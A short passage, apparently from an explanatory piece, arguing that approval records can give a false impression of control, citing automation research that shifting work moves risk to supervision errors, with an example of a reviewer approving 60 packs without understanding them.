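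Such a record can also give a false impression of control. Hassan and colleagues cite automation research that found that handing over more work shifted the risk from mistakes in doing the task to mistakes in supervising it, partly because supervisors lost track of what was happening. If Ana has to approve 60 packs before lunch, her name will be on all of them, but she may not have understood any of the changes.
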